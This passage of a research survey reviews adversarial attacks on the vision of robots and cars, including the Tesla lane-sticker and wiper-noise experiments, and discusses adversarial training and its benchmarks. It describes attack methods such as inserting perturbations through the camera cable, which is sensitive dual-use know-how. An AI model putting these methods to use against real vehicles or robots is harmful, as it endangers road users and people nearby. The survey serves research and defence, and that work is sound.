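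Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, replaced the fixed sticker with a small transparent display in front of the lens. When a second sensor detects a target such as a stop sign, the display shows a perturbation prepared for that target. The display's colours do not match the sensor's sensitivity, the short distance to the lens blurs the pattern, and the camera adjusts exposure and contrast, so Han and colleagues trained a network to predict these changes before computing the perturbations. Such a device is more flexible than a sticker, but larger and easier to find.

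### Changes to the camera's digital stream

In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) built a device that sits between a USB camera and the computer running the detector. The device adds a universal perturbation to every frame and sends the altered frame to the computer as if it were the camera. The attacker needs access to the cable but does not have to break into the computer.

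Wu and colleagues computed a perturbation that makes YOLO report objects that are not there. They used 30 seconds of simulated driving in one town and limited the change to eight levels. On that video, YOLO reported an average of 346 objects per frame. On videos from six other simulated maps, the average was between 25 and 100. An earlier attack with a constant step size produced about three at most. Wu and colleagues shrank the steps as the search progressed, which kept later steps from undoing earlier ones.

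They also computed a separate perturbation for each frame, at about 12 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, by reusing the previous frame's perturbation and adding one step. A slow camera therefore gives an attacker enough time to adapt to a changing view.

All these measurements come from recorded video. Wu and colleagues demonstrated the hardware but did not measure its effect on a moving robot. An attack that fills the picture with false objects might be easy to notice, and a car programmed to be cautious would probably stop.

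Li and Shang tested their attack on visual localisation outdoors, on a mobile robot and a drone that matched ten camera frames a second to 500 reference images. They computed the perturbations in advance and inserted one each second. Across six routes, the position errors were larger than in runs without an attack. This comparison does not show how much of the increase was due to the computed pattern, because any disturbance to the images might have increased the errors.

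The most complete failures came from a visible patch. In *PASA-KV* (2026), the researchers overlaid a 50 × 50 pixel square on 5% of the head camera's picture while a Piper robot arm handled household objects, and left the wrist camera's picture unchanged. The arm failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks that it could sometimes complete without the patch. Ten attempts is a small sample, because an arm that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten in a row about once in 20 series. But the same result on three tasks makes chance an unlikely explanation.

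The software put the patch in the same place each time, so it did not have to work from different views, and the researchers did not optimise it for them. People near the arm would have seen nothing unusual, but anyone watching the camera feed could have noticed the square.

### Small discs of noise on a LeoRover

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) offers the best opportunity to compare simulation with a real robot. The study used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that drives around a closed track marked with coloured tape. A network with five convolutional layers and two further layers turns each camera image into a speed and a rate of turn. The perturbation is made up of at most ten discs, each three to ten pixels in radius, which together cover less than 10% of the image.

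The noise inside the discs is random, and the search chooses only where to put them and how large to make them. It works in three stages:

1. It groups 16,048 driving images by their appearance and the rover's movement, and takes one from each of 51 groups.
2. It estimates how strongly each part of the picture influences the steering, and adds up the results for the 51 images.
3. It repeatedly adds, removes, moves or resizes discs, favouring influential areas. It keeps the candidates that offer the best trade-offs between a large change in steering and a small number of altered pixels.

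The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 25 brightness levels, so the discs are small but not faint.

Thirty searches produced 600 perturbations, which Sohail and colleagues tested in a simulator. They then chose 60 for the real rover, half of which had made the simulated rover leave the track. Each ran twice in simulation but only once on the rover. Comparing each simulated run with the rover's single result gives 120 comparisons:

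| | Rover left the track | Rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulator predicted a failure, it was nearly always correct (58 of 61 cases, a precision of 0.95). But it predicted only 58 of the 86 failures, a recall of 0.67. A safe result in simulation gave almost no reassurance, since the real rover left the track in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where the simulator predicted no failure.

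Both measures depend on how often the rover failed overall. Each rover run appears twice in the table, so 43 of the 60 perturbations made the rover leave the track, and a simulator that raised alarms at random would have had a precision of about 0.72. Recall also depends on the choice of equal numbers of simulated failures and successes. If 70% of all the perturbations fail in simulation, the median for the 30 searches, and the error rates in the table hold, recall for the full set would be about 0.82.

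The two tracks also differed. The simulated one was a large oval with long straight sections, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the rover less room to recover. Some of the missed failures may be due to this difference between the tracks rather than to the simulator's cameras or physics.

Perturbations that caused earlier failures in simulation also tended to cause earlier failures on the rover, with a correlation of 0.62. The paper reports this correlation for 27 perturbations, but its p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ fits 58 pairs, which would count most rover runs twice. With 27 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0006, so the relationship is probably real but less certain than the paper implies.

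It is harder to tell whether these results show an attack or a generally fragile robot. Sohail and colleagues call their work robustness testing. In simulation, a median of 70% of the perturbations from their guided search made the rover leave the track. For an unguided search, which placed the discs without information about which areas influenced the steering, the figure was 54%. Most of the effect therefore did not require knowledge of the network's inner workings, although the unguided search was not quite a test of random noise, because it also kept the best of its many candidates.

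This differs from the simulated robot arm that Zhang and colleagues attacked, where random noise had almost no effect but computed noise of the same strength caused failure. For the rover, dirt or raindrops on the lens might be more likely than an attacker to cause the same problem.

The hardware trials cannot separate the effect of the search from the rover's general sensitivity to noise, because they included no randomly placed discs. They also give no failure rate for the rover without a perturbation. The researchers checked that the rover could complete two normal laps after every recharge or reconnection, so a faulty robot is an unlikely explanation for 43 failures. But with only one run per perturbation, nobody can tell which of those failures would happen again. Repeating each run several times, and adding unaltered laps and random discs of the same size and number, would separate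 the two effects.

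## What commercial products and incident records show

Searches of the public record have found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously using a small perturbation against a robot or vehicle. Researchers have fooled commercial cars, but mostly with changes that people could see.

### Altered signs and production cars

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Some of them had also run the earlier stop-sign simulations. The team printed stickers based on three published attacks, which hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from a detector. The manufacturers' networks were secret, so the team computed the stickers on two public detectors and relied on them also working against the cars' networks.

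Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the stop sign every time. The other two, both on the same car, hid the sign in all three runs. The success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. One of the two successful attacks had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so results on research models did not reliably predict which products would fail.

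All 84 runs of the 28 combinations failed, so few of those attacks can work often under these conditions. Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, though, because an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing all three. The low speed may have helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30, so it has about six times as many frames in which to detect the sign.

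Three of the cars also kept signs in memory for much longer than an ordinary tracker, which typically drops an object within three seconds. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited. After a minute, these three cars still had the sign in memory, and they cleared it only when they drove past where it had been.

An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work every time the car could detect the sign, but an attack that makes the car detect a false sign only has to work once. If the car has five independent chances to detect a sign, and each attack works half the time at each chance, the hiding attack succeeds on 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of approaches, and the false sign succeeds on 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

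Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to printed attacks on research models, designed with full knowledge of the detector. One sticker hid a stop sign 57% of the time when they averaged over distances, but only 6.6% once they allowed for memory. A second sticker's success rate fell from 87% to 45%. A poster from the second sticker's designers, which makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, succeeded 88% of the time with memory included.

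Memory does not explain the differences between the real cars, though. The only car that any sticker fooled had this kind of memory, and no sticker fooled the car without it. The team did not test false signs on the cars, so the low success rate applies only to the harder attack. An attacker could also make a car detect a false stop sign by putting up a copy of a real one.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. The researchers matched the printed patterns to the signs' design so that people would be less likely to notice the changes. This result is consistent with the later one, since both studies show that an attack can work reliably on one product, and only the later study tested whether it works on others.

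### Noise inside a Tesla and stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports the clearest test of faint noise on a product. The lab studied a Model S running 2018 software. The car used a camera and a neural network to decide whether to turn on its wipers. The researchers had broken into the Autopilot computer, so they could replace an image just before it reached the network and read the resulting "rainy score", a number from 0 to 1.

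The researchers treated the network as a black box because they could not read all of its layers. They began with 50 random noise patterns and had the car score the image with each one added. They then repeatedly shifted each pattern toward a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version of any pattern, until the score stopped rising. The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. The researchers could hardly tell the altered image from the original. Each trial took at least a second, so this method was too slow to compute new noise for every camera frame while the car was moving.

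The researchers could not reproduce this noise outside the car, so they showed patterns on a television in front of the windscreen. Fine black and white speckles hardly raised the score, but a coarse texture resembling water or stone started the wipers.

They also attacked lane recognition, where, as with traffic signs, it was easier to add something false than to hide something real. Patches around a lane line made the car miss it, but the researchers thought a driver would notice them. A few small stickers at an intersection were more effective. With automatic steering on, the car mistook them for the continuation of its lane and steered into the oncoming lane.

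Only the noise inside the computer was close to invisible:

| Test | Change | Visible to people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, signs | Printed stickers | Yes | Two of 30 combinations hid the sign |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab, wipers | Noise added inside the computer | Hardly | Wipers started |
| Same lab, wipers | Pattern on a television | Yes | Wipers started |
| Same lab, hidden lane | Patches around the line | Yes | Car missed the line |
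| Same lab, false lane | Small stickers on the road | Yes, but easy to overlook | Car steered into the oncoming lane |

Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said that drivers would not encounter a television in front of the windscreen, that they could override the steering at any time, and that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. Tesla had an interest in playing down the findings, and some attacks may have gone undetected.

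### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched it for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. That search is now several years old, and the database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it concerns network intrusion and relies on the 2023 work. The database's reports also include Tencent Keen Security Lab's account of its own Tesla research, so an entry does not prove that an attack took place.

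The US research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The *Case Studies Page* of ATLAS's predecessor lists 11 cases, none involving a robot or vehicle. ATLAS includes a physical attack on a commercial face-identification service, but MITRE's own team carried it out, and PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels it an exercise. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed eight cases and also found none against a robot or vehicle. Both lists are early, so later cases may exist.

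One crime in that review suggests that attackers who can choose the images a recognition system receives don't need small perturbations. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the face recognition of a Chinese tax office and stole $77 million. The early MITRE list includes a camera hijack against a face-recognition system, which is probably the same case.

### Why the silence is weak evidence

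After a crash, an investigator reviewing recorded images would probably miss a change of a few brightness levels. To find it, they would need the exact pixel values that the network received. A camera like the Tesla's, with 1280 × 960 pixels at 16 bits per pixel, produces about 265 gigabytes an hour at 30 frames a second. Few machines keep that much raw data, and compressed video loses faint detail. If the attacker adds the noise after the recorder has copied the frame, even a perfect recording won't show it.

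A successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that 17.3% had seen someone or something circumvent an AI system. Only five people described attacks on machine learning, three of which were evasion. Two concerned autonomous vehicles whose image-recognition errors led to dangerous path planning, but the respondents doubted that the errors were caused deliberately.

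Companies also have few duties to report attacks. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues pointed out in *Position* (2024) that regulators would require the collection of AI safety incidents, but nobody had proposed a way to collect security incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues gathered 32 security incidents for *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) and found that published accounts leave out crucial information about the company and its system. Even the researchers who tested production cars agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the models exactly, so owners cannot find out which model the stickers fooled.

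Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, and they call for forensic research on adversarial examples. The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against a large campaign than against isolated attacks, because a series of similar crashes would probably lead to an investigation.

### Why attackers may prefer other methods

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing websites, which gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks, and the researchers found no sign that they had computed gradients.

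This sample could easily have missed the most successful attacks because it contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, while a strong gradient attack would make the detector confident that a malicious page was harmless. The researchers' second example, a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, avoids this problem. The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Query counts therefore leave out the time people spend on an attack. Both examples concern web pages, which are easy to change and test, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on robots.

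Attackers also often lack the access that research papers assume. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners. Of these, 4.1% said that outsiders could reach both their model and its inputs. The share was 34.6% for attacks that do not need access to the model. About 36% allowed outsiders no queries, and 16% allowed unlimited queries. Only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that many black-box attacks need.

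These figures are a poor guide to robots, since only about 9% of the respondents' companies were carmakers or their suppliers. Anyone in the same room can put an object in front of a robot's camera, and anyone who buys the robot may have a copy of its model. Another limitation is that the survey measured the access companies grant, not the access an intruder could obtain.

Raff and colleagues calculate when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model can afford to lose at most

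ordinary accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks.

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the comparison allows an accuracy loss of 0.95 percentage points. Attacks on a robot might be far rarer but more harmful. If one input in a million were an attack, and the resulting error did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the same comparison would allow a loss of only about 0.1 points. The acceptable loss depends on the attack rate and the harm an error causes, and the incident records are too incomplete to estimate either.

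But Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option for attackers if companies improve only their ordinary security. They also see a special risk for governments, whose adversaries have the resources to pursue many methods at once.

### What access to the camera stream would add

Security researchers have disclosed flaws in commercial robots that let outsiders watch the camera feed or, in some cases, control the machine. Watching the feed shows an attacker what the robot sees, which would help them position a poster or aim a projector, but it does not let them add noise to the feed.

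A RAND study of stealthy attacks on military systems describes the attacker's best case as altering the image digitally with full knowledge of the model. But an intruder who can change the frames often has simpler options. With the same kind of access that allowed the wiper attack, Tencent Keen Security Lab steered the Tesla with a gamepad, and could do so without limits when the car was parked or using adaptive cruise control at high speed. Raff and colleagues likewise argue that the security failures that let someone mount an adversarial attack on a company often leave the attacker with no need for one.

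An intruder who can alter the camera's frames, for example through a device on its cable, but can't send motor commands could still insert a whole false object. The strongest reason to use faint noise instead is to make sabotage look like a recognition error. This would matter most to an attacker who fears an investigation or wants to use the same access again.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should try to prevent. The text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks "where appropriate". It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a manufacturer might argue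 that protecting the camera stream is more appropriate than changing the classifier.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or natural causes. Article 15 of the Act covers both, but treats errors and faults separately from attacks. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

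## Adversarial training and how it scores under attack

Manufacturers that change the classifier itself usually start with adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images. When AutoAttack can change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, an ordinary network gets no CIFAR-10 images right, while the best adversarially trained networks get about 75% right. Adversarially trained networks also make more errors than ordinary ones on unaltered images, and studies of robots have found that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit.

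### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)].

The maximum is the evasion attacker's task, and the minimum is the trainer's. Finding the exact maximum is too slow for a large network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. With settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, the loop runs as follows:

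1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD, each of which changes pixel values by up to two levels.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights once, discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

The perturbations have to be new each time, because a network can learn to resist a fixed set of adversarial images and still fail on others.

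The four-value mug-or-bowl classifier shows how adversarial training affects the weights. Its mug image scores 0.2, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 8, so an attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.03 can lower the score by 0.24, to −0.04. Ordinary training computes the loss from 0.2, but adversarial training computes it from −0.04. The trainer can improve the score under attack by raising the original score or by shrinking the weights.

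Suppose a fifth input value is 0.01 above average in mugs and 0.01 below average in bowls. A weight of 5 on this value adds 0.05 to a mug's score but lets the attacker subtract 0.15. Ordinary training would keep the weight, but adversarial training would shrink it. The classifier then loses a weak but real clue, which is one reason accuracy on unaltered images tends to fall.

An update with k attack steps needs about k + 1 forward and backward passes through the network, or 11 for the loop above. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a ten-step update at nine times that for an ordinary one. Their figure is lower than 11 because the attack steps need gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights.

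### Balancing the two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues, who split the error under attack into ordinary errors and boundary errors, also designed a loss with a term for each. The method is called TRADES, and it minimises

loss(x, y) + β × [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))].

Here p(x) stands for the class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they change under attack and is zero if they don't change. The constant β sets the weight given to stability.

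Suppose a network gives "cup" a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, with "bowl" as the only other class. Its ordinary loss is 0.11 and its KL term is 0.23. A second, less confident network gives "cup" 0.75 on the clean image and 0.65 under attack, for an ordinary loss of 0.29 and a KL term of 0.02. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus β times the KL term, so the first network has the lower total when β is 0.5 (0.22 against 0.30), and the second has the lower total when β is 5 (0.40 against 1.24).

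Raising β does not always improve robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%. Robustness was highest at 3, whereas earlier work on convolutional networks had found 5 to be best.

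### One attack step and sudden collapse

Training with a single attack step needs about two passes per update and can work surprisingly well. An early version of the leaderboard, in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a robust accuracy of 43.2% on CIFAR-10 for *Fast is better than free*, a single-step method from 2020. Mądry and colleagues' much larger network, trained against many-step attacks, scored 44.0%.

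When a network is trained against a one-step attack, its robustness to stronger attacks can vanish, sometimes within a few passes through the data. This is called catastrophic overfitting. A one-step attack with a budget of eight levels always moves the full eight levels, so the network can reach a low training loss by becoming accurate at the end of that step, even if its loss is high halfway along. The one-step attack then appears harmless, while PGD, moving two levels at a time, finds the errors in between.

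*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares single-step training, which needs less computation, with ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At the usual budget of eight levels, a single-step method called N-FGSM had 22.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, only about one percentage point below the 23.8% for ten-step training. At 32 levels, N-FGSM collapsed to 0%, while ten-step training kept 4.1% and a modified single-step method kept 3.5%. None of the methods was much use at 32 levels, since a change that large is plainly visible and guessing would give 1%.

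### Overfitting and the need for more images

Even ten-step training can go on too long. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), and found that stopping at the peak gained about as much as most published refinements of adversarial training. On the early leaderboard, their model scored 53.4% and TRADES scored 53.1%, but their network was twice as wide.

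Accuracy under attack is still much lower on test images than on training images. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured this gap for one of the leading CIFAR-10 networks. Under a strong version of PGD, the network classified 93.4% of the training images correctly but only 73.9% of the test images. Without an attack, the figures were 99.2% and 93.3%.

How researchers find the peak also affects the scores they report. In their experiments on small networks, Amini and colleagues kept the version with the highest accuracy on attacked test images, which makes their scores slightly too high. Some other groups chose the version using images set aside from the training set. Wu and colleagues used the last version.

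Extra training images reduce overfitting and improve both clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists two versions of one large network from 2020. Clean accuracy was 85.3% without extra data and 91.1% with it, while robust accuracy was 57.1% without it and 65.9% with it.

More recent models are trained mostly on artificial images produced by diffusion models, a type of image generator. Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of real and generated images while keeping the length of training fixed. With only real CIFAR-10 photographs, their transformer had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% generated images, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%, and they were almost the same with 100%. Part of the difference comes from overfitting, since the network trained only on real photographs went through the same 50,000 images about a thousand times. For a robot's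 developers, who may have only a few thousand pictures of its surroundings, the need for data could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

### The highest scores so far

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and several adversarially trained ones. The robust figures give accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of eight levels. A WideResNet is a kind of convolutional network, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and width, in that order.

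| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 with a filter | 93.6% | 75.3% |

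Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, most of them drawn from a set of 300 million generated images and the rest from real ones. The network has about 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes they give for shallower versions. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images were only 32 pixels square.

The top score warrants some caution. Amini and colleagues added a filter before each activation function in Bartoldson's finished network. The filter uses the average and standard deviation of each feature channel over the training images, and replaces values close to the average with the average itself. For example, if a channel averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a filter with a width of 0.25 turns every value between 1.75 and 2.25 into 2. This removes small fluctuations around the average, including those an attacker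 causes.

Within that range the filter's gradient is zero, so attacks that rely on gradients can also miss perturbations that would work. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two other tests on a small network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradient, accuracy was still higher with the filter (60.3%) than without it (57.4%). They also designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes the filter would block. It left 53.6% of the images correctly classified, whereas AutoAttack's versions of PGD, which took no account of the filter, left only 50.4%. Because the adaptive attack was weaker than the standard one, it is poor evidence of robustness. The gain of 1.6 points over Bartoldson's original network may therefore partly reflect weak attacks, and the 75.0% from Wu and colleagues, who used a standard transformer without a filter, is a safer guide to the state of the art.

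Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen mainly through larger models and datasets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion web images. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to four levels. The robust accuracy was 11.4 points above the previous best.

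Most web images have captions but no class labels, so the researchers used a fixed text encoder to turn each caption into features. The attack moves the image's features away from the caption's features, and training moves them back toward the caption's. CLIP learns in a similar way, so the method could in principle produce robust encoders for the newer robots that rely on CLIP.

To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues trained first on shrunken images with one attack step, then briefly on full-size images with three. In a trial on a smaller transformer, shrinking the images to half their width cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final period on full-size images, robust accuracy was 39.3%.

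Changing a network's design can also make it more robust. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the first stage of a transformer, which cuts the picture into squares, with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness to the kind of attack used in training, and improved robustness to other kinds even more.

Small differences between ImageNet scores mean little unless the test images are the same. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, Swin-L, a robust transformer with 197 million parameters, scored 59.6%, and Amini's filter raised this to 62.1%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 62.3% for a Swin-L without the filter, on a different sample of 1,000 images. The standard error for a sample of 1,000 is about 1.5 points.

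Black-box attacks, which don't use the model's weights, succeed less often against these models than attacks that do. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the best black-box attack on a robust Swin-L succeeded 12.5% of the time. AutoAttack, which uses the weights, succeeds on about a quarter of the images that the Swin-L on RobustBench would otherwise classify correctly. The black-box attacks worked best when the attacker's substitute model was also adversarially trained, because robust networks have similar gradients even when their designs differ. But those perturbations worked less well on ordinary networks, so an attacker has to guess which kind a robot uses.

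### What the scaling studies predict

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect generated images, their main formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last, E, remains however large they become.

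The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, which matches the paper's estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available at the time. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for the paper's best network, so the forecast extends far beyond the data. It also assumes training methods stay the same.

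The formulas are more reliable near the sizes the researchers tested. In that range, they indicated that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used this finding to build a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6%. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, needed about the same computation to train, and scored 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that halving a network's size without losing robustness adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training. A robot runs its network on every frame, often on a small onboard computer, so its developers have good reason to accept longer training in return for a smaller network.

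Nobody has shown a similar ceiling on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues used about five times as many parameters and a thousand times as many images, and robust accuracy was still rising. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger models resist visible changes better, but this is a separate finding because most of their models had no adversarial training.

### The accuracy cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. How much accuracy the robust models lose depends heavily on which ordinary model is the baseline. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

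| Test and training budget | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same or a similar design | Against exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight levels | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, eight levels | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, four levels | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

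The best ordinary models often have newer designs and far more training data, so the gaps in the first column are only partly due to adversarial training. Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but about half the robust models have no published ordinary counterpart with exactly the same design. For most of these, Bunzel used a related network instead. The robust WideResNet-94-16 with Amini's filter, for example, is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model but only 1.7 below its stand-in, a much smaller WideResNet. An ordinary network of the same size would probably do better than the stand-in, so the loss from adversarial training likely lies between the two figures.

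The drop in accuracy from adversarial training is uncertain even when the robust and ordinary models share the same design. Bunzel takes 96.0% as the ordinary accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists 94.8%. The choice of training recipe alone therefore changes the measured drop by more than a percentage point. For ImageNet, Bunzel uses the original published weights instead of later, more accurate versions, which may understate the drop. Some robust models also used extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which has the same effect.

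VanillaBench tries to account for extra training data by giving separate figures for ordinary models trained without it. This doesn't seem to work, because CoCa, which was trained on billions of web images, is the best ImageNet model both with and without the filter, at 91.0%.

The most robust ImageNet model in the comparison scores 62.1%, but the comparison does not include Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter model. That model's clean accuracy of 83.9% is 7.1 points below that of the best ordinary model but 1.3 points above the median. An engineer who compares it with the network already in an older robot might find no loss of accuracy, while one who could run the best ordinary model would see a considerable loss.

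A typical robust ImageNet model misclassifies, on average, 85 more of every 1,000 unaltered images than an ordinarily trained model of the same design, but it classifies 47% of attacked images correctly. If the ordinary model gets no attacked images right and all errors do equal harm, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of all images.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. Tsipras and colleagues' toy model, in which accuracy and robustness must conflict, therefore does not determine the size of the current loss, although it may describe part of it.

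### Other norms, larger budgets and bad weather

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change it used. A small network that Amini and colleagues trained against eight-level perturbations had the following accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the budget grew:

| Budget in brightness levels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 68.9% | 49.1% | 28.1% | 12.0% |

At twice the training budget, it did barely better than guessing, which would score 10%. Training against larger perturbations helps only to a degree. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a similar network trained with a budget of 16 levels scored 22.3% at that budget, and one trained with 32 levels scored 11.5% at 32.

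Robustness carries over better to other norms when the budgets are modest. Amini and colleagues' small network, trained only against L-infinity perturbations, had 60.0% accuracy against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. RobustBench lists 67.7% for a network of similar design trained against L2 perturbations. Wang and colleagues' large ImageNet model, also trained only against L-infinity perturbations, scored 70.4% with an L2 budget of 2, almost the same as against L-infinity attacks.

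The model scored lower, at 46.7%, with an L1 budget of 75. The L1 norm is the sum of all the absolute changes, so this budget lets an attacker turn 25 pixels from black to white, which is still only a tiny part of the picture. A sticker or patch changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, and none of these scores measures how the model would cope with one.

Training on visible changes has a similar limit. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 networks on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The networks learned to cope with patterns of a different shape, but not with patterns in different colours.

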